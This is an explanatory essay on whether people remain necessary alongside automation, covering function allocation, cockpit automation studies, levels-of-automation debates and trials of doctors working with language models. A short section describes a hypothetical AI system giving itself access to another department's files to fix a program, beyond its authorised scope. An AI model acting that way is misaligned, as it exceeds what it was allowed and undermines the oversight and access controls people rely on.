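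Some entries have disappeared from the list, but that does not show that they all will. Accepting responsibility is particularly hard to fit into Hancock's argument, because courts and employers decide who answers for a mistake, and a machine does not acquire responsibility by performing better. Hancock also offers his paper as a provocation, citing the psychologist John Watson's view that a balanced argument makes no impact. He presents examples and a forecast, but no measurements of how quickly people are leaving different kinds of work. *Are humans still necessary?*, by See, Gilpin-McMinn and colleagues, followed up his question with a debate, opinion polls, roundtable discussions and queries to AI systems. These are reasonable ways to find out what people in the field expect, but they cannot show whether a particular system would run better without its operators.

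METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how quickly they are improving at longer tasks. It estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is the length of task the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

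METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the second figure is only a lower bound. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear criteria for success, which many jobs lack. Somebody also has to check the results of a model that fails half the time. If the chance of failure were the same in every minute of a task, a model that completes half of its 16-hour tasks would complete 99 per cent of tasks lasting about 14 minutes. Real failures may follow a different pattern, but the calculation shows that a 50 per cent horizon can be far longer than the tasks a model completes reliably enough for a designer to remove the person. Even so, the growth from minutes to hours seriously weakens any defence of human involvement that relies on a task being too long for a machine.

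### Systems that exceed their instructions

Some failures come from a machine doing more than its instructions allow. For example, a developer might cancel the release of an AI model because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

A capability test can miss this kind of failure. Suppose a manager tells an AI system to repair a program, and the system gives itself access to another department's files to do so. A test that checks only whether the program now works will record a success. A more capable system may also find more ways around a restriction, so the problem may not disappear as scores improve.

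A driverless taxi has far fewer ways to exceed its instructions than a general-purpose system with access to a company's computers. The taxi can steer, accelerate, brake and signal, and its designers can list much of what might go wrong. The general-purpose system can do things that nobody thought to forbid. Waymo's record with driverless taxis is therefore a poor guide to whether such a system could work unsupervised.

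A developer that finds such behaviour in tests needs people to set limits and decide whether to release the model. But once the system is running, restricting which files and programs it can reach might work better than having a person watch it, since it may act too quickly for anyone to follow.

### Unnecessary for one task or for all work

Lifts have run without operators for decades, and hardly anyone would argue for bringing them back. Waymo's figures suggest that its taxis don't need a driver in the car either, at least on the city streets where they already operate. In both cases, the machine has a narrow task and there is an agreed way to count its failures. Anyone who wants to keep a person at the controls in such cases needs evidence that the person would improve the results, or another reason, such as accountability.

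More cases like these would not be enough to support Hancock's general forecast. Waymo's comparison does not cover driving in snow, and even a perfect record in snow would not show whether a hospital could do without nurses. Much of a nurse's work, such as deciding which of two frightened patients to sit with, has no measure equivalent to a crash rate. People would first have to agree on what counts as doing the job well, and a machine's better score on their chosen measure would not settle that question.

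## Can work be split into separate tasks?

Researchers can compare a driverless taxi with a human driver because carrying passengers across a city is a fairly self-contained job. Function allocation needs a finer division because it splits a single job between a person and a machine. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that this method cannot help people and automation work together, however much designers refine it. They mainly criticized the Fitts list, but their argument also counts against the later levels and stages of automation.

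### The case against "who does what"

A designer who allocates tasks from a list of strengths assumes that one task can move to the machine without disturbing the others. Suppose a hospital ward replaces the nurses' regular checks with sensors that measure each patient's pulse, temperature and breathing. A nurse who takes a pulse also sees that the patient is pale and hears that he hasn't been eating. Nobody listed these observations as tasks, because nurses made them while taking the measurements, so the ward loses them when the sensors take over.

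The designer also assumes that people and machines have fixed abilities, an idea Dekker and Woods called false. Nurses who see continuous readings on a screen may get better at spotting a slow decline and worse at judging a patient by sight. The designer compared the sensors with nurses who worked without them, but after a year the ward may have no nurses who still work that way.

Automation also creates new work. Somebody has to attach the sensors, set the alarm limits for each patient and decide which of three alarms to answer first. In 1997 Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings gave the name "substitution myth" to the belief that a machine can replace a person in a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged.

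Dekker and Woods concluded that the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, and counting the tasks assigned to people and machines can't show this. Dekker and Woods wanted developers to ask, "How do we make them get along together?" instead of asking who does what.

Hollnagel and Dekker object to comparing people with machines. In their view, engineers who did so then looked for ways to make people perform as reliably as machines, through training, design and automation.

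The premises are convincing for many jobs, but they don't fully support the conclusion. The ward manager still has to decide whether to buy the sensors and who will answer the alarms at night, and these are questions about who does what. Designers could also add the new work to the list of tasks if they can foresee it. If nobody discovers the new work until nurses have used the sensors for six months, an allocation made on paper is much less useful. Some of the best-known evidence on how much designers can foresee comes from airline cockpits.

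### Pilots surprised by the flight computer

An airliner's flight management system can fly most of a planned route. The pilots enter the route with its altitudes and speeds, then choose among modes that determine how the aircraft follows it. The system can also change modes without a command. For example, if a pilot selects a climb rate too high for the aircraft to keep a safe speed, the system switches to a different climb mode.

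Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots coped with this system in the Boeing 737-300. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. In Earl Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. The 737 pilots gave similar ratings, and Sarter and Woods also asked them to describe the surprises.

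One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control had them level off at 29,000. The crew did not change the planned altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where they should have begun descending, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots had worked out why, they were well past that point. Once they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. This set off an alert at air traffic control and pushed the speed up to the maximum.

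Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. In 54 reports the computer rejected a pilot's entry, usually because the airline used three slightly different versions of the software, each of which required a different format for certain entries. The pilots got an "Invalid Entry" message that did not show the right format, often when they were short of time. They had to remember which version each aircraft had, and a designer dividing the work into tasks would be unlikely to list that one.

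In their second study, Sarter and Woods watched ten crews train for the 737-300. The crews learned the routine procedures quickly. But some pilots who could describe how the automatic throttle behaved in a normal take-off could not apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

The third study tested this directly. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the 737-300, and six had nearly finished training. Fewer than six had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is still increasing power for take-off, so if a pilot only pulls the levers back, it moves them forward again. Sixteen of the twenty did not mention disconnecting it.

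Seven pilots did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing signals. They would need to do this if a controller told them to turn at once to avoid another aircraft. Later in the approach, the researchers cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The main sign of the failure was that some markings disappeared from a display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

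These studies are good evidence that automation gave pilots new things to know and keep track of, and that this caused difficulty mainly in unusual situations. Woods drew the general lesson in AIN's *Cockpit automation still very much a work in progress* (2008), calling it a myth that airlines need to invest less in human expertise as they invest more in automation.

These findings do not show how common the problems were, since only about 15 per cent of the pilots answered the questionnaire, and those who had had problems were probably more likely to reply. The pilots also answered the questions about the aborted take-off before the flight, and they might act differently with the levers moving under their hands. Sarter and Woods did not run the same flight in an older cockpit, so they could not say whether the new errors outnumbered the old ones that automation had removed.

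The studies also don't show that designers were wrong to divide the work into tasks. Sarter and Woods blamed displays that gave weak feedback and pilots' incomplete understanding of how the modes interact, and they recommended better displays and continuing training. Experience seemed to help with some errors. Five of the six trainees, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots, at least once entered a new target but forgot to switch on the mode that would use it. Someone who believes in function allocation could accept all of this and add "keep track of the mode" to the pilot's column, but the difficulty of that task depends almost entirely on what the computer displays. A designer who handles the pilot's and computer's columns separately will therefore misjudge it.

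### What a machine needs to be a team player

If coordination is the problem, designers need to know what makes a machine easy to coordinate with. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) gives two basic requirements. Observability means that people can see what the machine is doing and will do next. Directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to.

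In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) built on research into how people work together. They describe people who do something jointly as entering into a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out. Drivers, for example, have such an agreement about the rules of the road. A driver rushing somebody to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others that the car is no longer predictable.

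Besides the compact, partners must be able to predict and direct one another. They also need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. In an army exercise that researchers observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it. He had to telephone to check, which was an aide's job.

Current autopilots show why observability matters. When ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without showing the crew that it is doing so. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the autopilot is near the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over an aircraft that is already hard to handle. The usual solution is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues thought such alarms nearly always sound too early, and become a nuisance, or too late to help.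 A good human copilot would mention that the controls were getting heavy. To build a machine that does the same, designers must decide what counts as struggling rather than failing in each situation.

Predictability can conflict with other design goals. A machine that keeps adapting to its operator's style becomes harder to anticipate, so the operator may hesitate to adapt to it. This is a real objection to some kinds of adaptive automation, but it would hardly apply to a change at a fixed time, like the ten minutes of manual control in the 1996 experiment.

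To make machines directable, the authors favoured "policies", which are explicit limits on what a machine may do. People can change these limits during the work without rewriting the program. If a machine does badly at one kind of job, its supervisor can tighten the limits for that job straight away.

Under the rest of the ten challenges, a machine should also be able to model its partners' intentions, notice when they are in difficulty, negotiate over goals and direct their attention without flooding them with messages. It should also help to limit the time spent signalling and checking on one another. Klein and colleagues admitted that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a human compact, and suggested that one might some day take part as a young child or a novice does. That forecast now looks cautious in one respect, because current language models can discuss goals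 and plans in ordinary conversation. But a machine may describe its plan fluently and still do something else, in which case its actions are not predictable.

Other designers have taken up these requirements. The National Academies drew on them for a report on people working with automation, and SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) lists observability, predictability and directability among its terms for designing AI assistants. The popularity of these requirements does not show that they work. The ten challenges give a designer goals, but do not specify how observable a machine has to be, or when another display would take up more of the operator's attention than it saves. Calling a machine a team member can also distract a designer from specifying what it is supposed to do.

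### Why the Fitts list survives

Fitts himself turned against the list. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make one, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". But the list was still the most widely used technique for allocating functions in the late 1990s.

Its defenders treat it as a scientific theory that explains which functions engineers automate, and say that critics mistake it for a procedure for designing a control room. The theory predicts that engineers will automate a function once machines surpass people at it, and leave it to people until then. Seventy years of automation fit this prediction fairly well. Machines took over routine and repetitive work first, and people in highly automated systems still mostly oversee the system as a whole and improvise when something unexpected happens.

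The defenders also point out that the 1951 report was less naive than the critics suggest. It gave early warnings about fading skills and sudden takeovers. Fitts and his colleagues did not think anyone could describe human judgement and improvisation in mechanical terms, so they were hardly treating people as interchangeable with machines.

The left-over practice, though, offers a competing explanation of which tasks get automated. A company that automates whatever it can at a profit will often automate what machines do better, as the list predicts, but it may also automate tasks that machines do worse and more cheaply. Many companies, for example, answer the telephone with a recorded menu although most callers would prefer a person, which cost predicts and the list does not. More importantly, the list could be right about which tasks machines take over and still be useless for explaining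 what happens to the people afterwards, which was the subject of Dekker and Woods's complaint.

The defenders of the Fitts list are more convincing when they criticize the alternatives, "complementarity" and "teamwork". These concepts draw attention to things a designer should consider, but they do not settle whether to automate a particular function. They are also hard to test, because if a project that aimed for teamwork goes badly, its supporters can always answer that the machine was not a good enough team player. The claims in the Fitts list are at least specific enough to be proved wrong, and some are now false.

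The later allocation models are not based on the crude form of the substitution myth. When Parasuraman and colleagues proposed the four-stage model, they agreed with Woods that automation changes people's work. The disagreement is about whether a designer can predict the change from the stage and level of automation, before anyone has used the machine.

### The exchange over levels of automation

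The fullest argument about this took place in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber opened it with an article on the weaknesses of stages and levels of automation, though he had worked on such scales himself. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he noted complaints that designers should never use some of the levels, that the levels do not show who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question. He also accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results.

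To remedy this, Kaber proposed that researchers describe how people respond to different levels of automation and then build those descriptions into more detailed frameworks, as he summarised in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019). As an example, he reworked the car industry's automation scale. At level 3 of that scale, the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver takes over when asked. Kaber wanted this level to involve the person more, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings and monitoring the system.

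In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the framework he had helped create. He thought simplifying parts of it and elaborating others could answer some of Kaber's doubts about using it in design. He treated the degree of automation as a trade-off, with more automation bringing both gains and losses. A model like this can be useful without exact figures, as long as it gets the direction of each effect right.

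Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that the framework got even the direction right once the work became complex. They had spent about twenty years running realistic simulations of industrial control. The strongest support for the framework was an analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that pooled 18 experiments, but only four of these included non-students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise.

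Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four separately and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators. In normal conditions, performance improved with the degree of automation in one of the five experiments, worsened in another, and showed no relationship in the other three. Five experiments with different tasks and mixed results are a weak basis for predicting what will happen in a refinery or for concluding that there is no pattern. An experiment that finds no significant effect may have had too few participants to detect one, and trained crews are hard to recruit in large numbers.

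They also had evidence from practice. A US government report on flight-deck systems found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots could switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in different combinations, which did not fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, the speaker asked whether anybody there had found the levels useful, and nobody had. These examples count against a single scale for a whole aircraft or rig. They are weaker evidence against the four-stage model, which already rates each stage separately, although Jamieson and Skraaning warned that adding more and more scales would end in describing each case without making general predictions.

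Better data may not fix the approach. Jamieson and Skraaning quote Harold Price's 1985 warning that allocation methods depended on large amounts of data about human performance, adjusted to the conditions of each new design. Price said that such data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed, and they also named questions that levels of automation leave out. These included whether operators in a highly automated nuclear plant should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represents them all, and whether one operator should communicate with the automation privately or the whole crew should hear the exchange. They agreed with Woods only in part, because they thought that designers who focused on teamwork or trust alone would narrow their options in much the same way.

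Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the original scale in 1978, doubted that function allocation could ever become a science. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error."

### Analysing how the partners depend on each other

Matthew Johnson joined the exchange together with Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who had both helped write the ten challenges. They proposed that designers analyse how people and machines depend on each other instead of choosing a level of automation.

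In an interdependence analysis, the designer lists the activities in a job and the abilities each one requires. For each ability, the designer records whether the person could supply it alone, supply it but not reliably, supply only part of it, or not supply it at all, and then does the same for the machine. The designer then asks how each could help the other. Some help is essential because neither can manage alone, while other help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. For each kind of help they choose to support, designers work out what the person and the machine must be able to see, predict and direct in each other.

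In the case of the 737 that failed to descend, a designer using a table of strengths would assign "calculate and fly the descent" to the computer, which does it more precisely than a pilot. An interdependence analysis would also show that the computer cannot receive instructions from air traffic control, so it depends on the pilots to enter a change of altitude. The pilots depend on the computer to show them that it is not going to descend, and why. This would give the designer a reason to add a message, a minute before the descent point, warning that the altitude in the plan does not match the aircraft's altitude.

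The method begins with a list of activities, as function allocation does. Using it therefore means accepting that designers can divide work into parts to think about it, as long as they also record the connections between the parts. It is no better than function allocation at finding a connection nobody has thought of. For example, a designer who did not expect an airline to run three versions of the software would leave that out of either table.

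Allocation methods have been moving in the same direction. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs between alternative arrangements. The paper also calls for methods that consider more than who does what. Palanque (2025) divides cooperative work into production, coordination and communication. In those terms, traditional allocation covers production well enough, and Dekker and Woods's objection is that it leaves out coordination and communication.

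### Facts and purposes

Part of this disagreement is about what a model is for. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank offered their levels to counter the notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended them as guidance for design. Such a scale is not defective because it cannot guide the design of a cockpit. The same is true of the Fitts list, read as a theory of what engineers automate. Jamieson and Skraaning wanted a model that would help an engineer build a plant, and they judged the levels by that standard. More experiments will not settle which standard is right, but anyone who recommends a model to designers has accepted that it should be judged by whether it helps them design.

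Other parts of the dispute are factual, such as whether the degree of automation predicts how experienced operators perform in complex work, and whether designers can foresee most of the new work that a machine creates. The second question could be tested by having designers write down their predictions, task by task, before a system goes into service and checking them a year later. If the predictions were mostly right across several different workplaces, that would count heavily against Dekker and Woods, who held that such methods cannot provide progress. If operators kept running into serious difficulties that no such analysis had listed, that would count against the defenders of allocation.

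A controlled experiment could compare the two approaches using four versions of the same control-room computer. Two would make the decisions automatically and two would leave them to the operators. In each pair, one version would show clearly what it was doing and would do next, and the other would show very little. Experienced crews would use each version long enough to get used to it and would encounter some faults during that time.

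If the crews did better under one division of the work, whichever display they had, designers would have good reason to settle the allocation first, as Parasuraman and Wickens recommended. If the display made a large difference and the allocation made hardly any, Dekker and Woods would have been right to change the question. The best allocation might also depend on the display, if automatic decisions worked well only when operators could follow them. Designers would then have to choose the two together.

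## Does a person with a machine do better than the machine alone?

Woods's criterion was that a person and a machine together should do better than either could alone. In most relevant experiments, the machine gives an answer and the person accepts or replaces it. Simple algebra shows how well the person has to choose which answers to replace.

### A person who filters the machine's answers

Suppose a machine answers a question correctly with probability *p*. A person reviews the answer, rejecting it with probability *f* if it is right and *h* if it is wrong, and replaces any rejected answer with their own. The replacement is right with probability *a* if the machine was right and *b* if the machine was wrong. Usually *a* is higher than *b*, because questions the machine gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

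The accuracy of the pair is:

*p*(1 − *f*) + *pfa* + (1 − *p*)*hb*

The first term covers right answers that the person accepts. The second covers right answers that the person rejects and then reaches independently, like a doctor who distrusts a diagnosis, works through the case and arrives at the same one. The third covers the machine's mistakes that the person corrects. Subtracting *p*, the machine's own accuracy, shows that the person helps only if:

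(1 − *p*)*hb* > *pf*(1 − *a*)

The left side is the share of all questions on which the person corrects the machine, and the right side is the share on which the person changes a right answer to a wrong one. In an invented example, a person with *f* = 0.1, *h* = 0.5, *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4 works with each of two different machines.

| | Strong machine | Weaker machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the machine alone | 0.900 | 0.700 |
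| Wrong answers corrected | +0.020 | +0.060 |
| Right answers spoiled | −0.027 | −0.021 |
| Accuracy of the pair | 0.893 | 0.739 |

This person is a fairly good judge of the machine's answers, rejecting wrong ones five times as often as right ones. They still make the strong machine's results slightly worse, because it produces nine right answers for every wrong one, and they spoil more right answers than they correct wrong ones. With these figures, the person improves the results only if the machine is right less than about 87 per cent of the time. To improve on the strong machine, they would have to catch more than two-thirds of its mistakes instead of half, or reject fewer than about 7 per cent of its right answers.

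The illustration keeps the person's four probabilities the same for both machines, but in practice they would probably change. A better machine may make mistakes that are harder to spot, and people who come to trust it may reject fewer of its answers, right or wrong. The formula also counts every mistake equally, but a hospital might prefer the pair at 0.893 if the person catches the mistakes that would kill patients.

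### Better than the person, or better than both

An experiment can test whether a person and a machine together do better than the person alone, which researchers call augmentation. It can also test whether they do better than whichever of the two performs best alone, which researchers call synergy and which is the only one of the two gains that meets Woods's criterion.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine results on different scales, it used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The experiments supplied 370 such comparisons.

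On average, the human–machine pairs did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or machine did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair scored at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, adding the AI produced synergy (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did, adding a person lowered performance relative to the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for different tasks, with the AI right 73 per cent of the time in each. In telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, still less than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds,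 they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

Since *p* was 0.73 in both tasks, the difference must come from the people. Someone who knows birds is more likely to notice when the machine misidentifies one and to name the right bird instead. In the review task, people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for deciding whether to overrule the machine.

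The kind of task mattered too. The average *g* for synergy was −0.27 in experiments where people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 in those where they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks was not, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something often combines an idea, which a person may supply better, with routine details that a machine fills in well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision instead of dividing the work.

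The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly too demanding. The better one is identified after the results are known, but an employer has to choose in advance. The higher of two measured averages is also sometimes higher by luck. These problems are unlikely to explain a deficit as large as 0.54.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments on generative AI, which includes language models such as GPT-4, and extract the results. Their run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

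Almost none of the studies overlap with those of 2024, so the agreement is good evidence that the pattern did not depend on older AI. The automated method may have introduced errors, though. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. Removing eight experiments with unusual results shrank the deficit to −0.20.

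Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the main analyses measured the AI alone. The other 397 can show that an AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI. All the experiments come from peer-reviewed papers, which take a year or more to appear, so they provide little direct evidence about the newest models. If those models are right more often, the filtering formula suggests that people will find it harder to improve on their answers.

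Even experts can do worse with an AI than the AI does alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an experiment on tutoring decisions in which the AI alone was right 80 per cent of the time. In most conditions, people who worked with it were less accurate than that. Novices followed the AI more readily than experts did, which made them more accurate overall, but they did worse when the AI was wrong.

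### Doctors with language models

Some of the most careful trials with professionals come from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

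The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 per cent.

Many of the doctors may never have seen an answer worth 92 per cent, so the trial does not show that they rejected excellent answers. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own, and eight of the 50 had never used a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that nobody tested the proposed explanations, which include poor instructions to the model, doctors' attachment to their first idea, and dismissal of correct suggestions.

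A trial on diagnosing kidney disease came closer to separating them. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group first diagnosed each case themselves, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 that the researchers had prepared in advance, and could revise their answer. Participants did not write the model's instructions, so poor instructions on their part cannot explain the result. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

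Doctors without AI were right in 37.2 per cent of cases, and doctors with it in 57.5 per cent. GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1 per cent. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 responses that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a mistaken suggestion.

In this trial, the doctors lost far more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Even if the model had been wrong in all 69 cases that the doctors first got right, those cases would not have made up for the 93. A warning to be more sceptical would probably have made these doctors less accurate, although designers often worry that people will believe a machine too readily.

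The control group had no reference sources, unlike the one in the GPT-4 trial, so the 20-point gain over unaided doctors may be larger than it would be in practice. This does not affect the gap between the aided doctors and the model.

Other trials have found that a model helps people. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5 per cent of the diagnoses by students with a language model were correct, compared with 32.4 per cent by students without one. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 doctors worked through five cases about how to treat patients, and half of the doctors used GPT-4. Mitchell (2025), writing for one of the hospitals involved, reports in *Better Together* that doctors with access to a chatbot did better on several patient-care tasks and spent more time on the cases. The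 researchers also scored GPT-4 alone and found no significant difference between it and the doctors who used it. "Better" in the headline means better than doctors without a chatbot, but Woods's criterion also requires people with a chatbot to do better than the chatbot alone.

The medical evidence is still inconclusive, even when studies are pooled. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten suitable peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Combined scores for diagnosis and treatment were about 5 points higher with a model than without one, but this figure comes from only two studies, and the predicted range for a new study ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In the studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results.

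### What written cases leave out

The score for a model "alone" reflects some human work. In the GPT-4 trial, clinicians had interviewed and examined the patients, ordered tests and summarised the results before the model received the cases. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor. The doctor's advantage may lie in noticing, for example, that a patient is vague about his drinking, which a written case either already records or leaves out.

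Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models. The models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Before replacing doctors because of the 92 per cent figure, a hospital manager would need to know how the model performs with real patients who have not yet told anyone what is wrong.

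*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the trial closest to ordinary practice, which took place in 16 primary-care facilities in Kenya. In the trial, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients, about half of them with help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the model but was also compatible with no effect.

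With failures this rare, even a trial of nearly 10,000 patients can miss a modest benefit. Clinical officers were in charge of the patients in both groups, so the trial did not test what the model would do alone. It does show that a large gain on written puzzles may not lead to a measurable gain for patients.

### Most experiments test the design Woods rejected

In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Woods had predicted that such a person would probably add nothing to the machine and might make the result worse. The experiments mostly support this prediction when the AI is better at the task than the person, but the same arrangement produced a clear gain when the person was better.

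For the same reason, the disappointing averages do not refute his proposal. He wanted the machine to help people form and correct their own plans, and a trial of a program that gives answers cannot show whether that would work. Someone who favours full automation can accept the same results and propose removing the person instead. Choosing between these remedies requires experiments in which the machine does something other than give an answer.

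A chatbot does not fit neatly into either of Woods's designs. His imaginary consultant ran the session and asked for the data it needed, but the doctors in the 2024 trial could ask GPT-4 anything, in any order, or ignore it. They could have asked it to criticise a diagnosis. Yet they scored about the same as doctors without it, which suggests that controlling the conversation is not enough if users have not learned what to ask.

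### Machines that criticise

The best medical test of a critic so far is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the GPT-4 trial. They instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner. The doctor and the program each assessed the case. The program then produced a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the doctor could discuss it before giving a final answer.

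Seventy doctors took part, with the same cases and scoring as before. Of these, 27 saw the program's assessment before giving their own, and 43 gave their own first. Their results can be set beside those of the 2024 trial and the kidney trial:

| Trial | What the model provided | Doctors without it | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Whatever the doctor asked for | 74% | 76% | 92% |
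| Bentegeac and colleagues | A fixed suggestion after the doctor's first answer | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | An assessment, then a comparison if wanted | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | An assessment and a critical comparison | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The figures for Goh and colleagues are medians, and those for Everett and colleagues are averages. The doctors who worked with the critic came much closer to the model's score than those who had an ordinary chatbot in 2024. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, though the model's score is based on only 30 answers. On this evidence, doctors working with the critic roughly matched the model but did not beat it.

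Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to tailoring the program for collaboration. Their trial cannot establish this, because no group used an ordinary chatbot. In the trial of treatment decisions, doctors with an ordinary chatbot also roughly matched the model. Doctors had also become more familiar with these tools in the year or so since the 2024 trial. In that trial 16 per cent of doctors used a language model at least weekly, compared with 39 per cent in the later one.

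According to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the figure of 75 per cent for unaided doctors comes from the answers they gave before seeing the program's opinion. Some of their improvement to 82 per cent may therefore come from looking at the case again.

It is also unclear whether the criticism caused the improvement. Doctors who saw the program's assessment first could skip the critical comparison, but their total score was at least as high as that of doctors who gave their own assessment first. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. If criticism of the doctor's own plan were the main benefit, one would expect them to score lower.

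One reason may be that the critic was less independent than its designers intended. They had instructed the program to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. Yet in a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the program's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent where the program went first. The doctor's answers had evidently influenced the program's output, which is the shared weakness that Woods warned about in redundant arrangements. A designer could avoid much of this by having the program produce its list before it receives the doctor's.

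The doctor-first arrangement still helped more often than it hurt. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the program's output and fell in 12.

### Making people think before they agree

Simpler changes to a program can also affect whether people think about its answers. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 people on "cognitive forcing", which means designing the exchange so that people have to think about the problem before accepting an answer. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw an explanation beside the answer. But they gave their lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced this error, so a company that chose its software by customer satisfaction might drop them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions designed to make users reason about an AI's answers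 helped them recognise flawed claims.

A design that reduces accepted errors by making people slower to agree may also make them reject more right answers, so it does not necessarily improve their decisions. In the filtering formula, it raises *h* but may also raise *f*. The kidney specialists had already rejected too much, so a design that only made them more cautious could have lowered their score.

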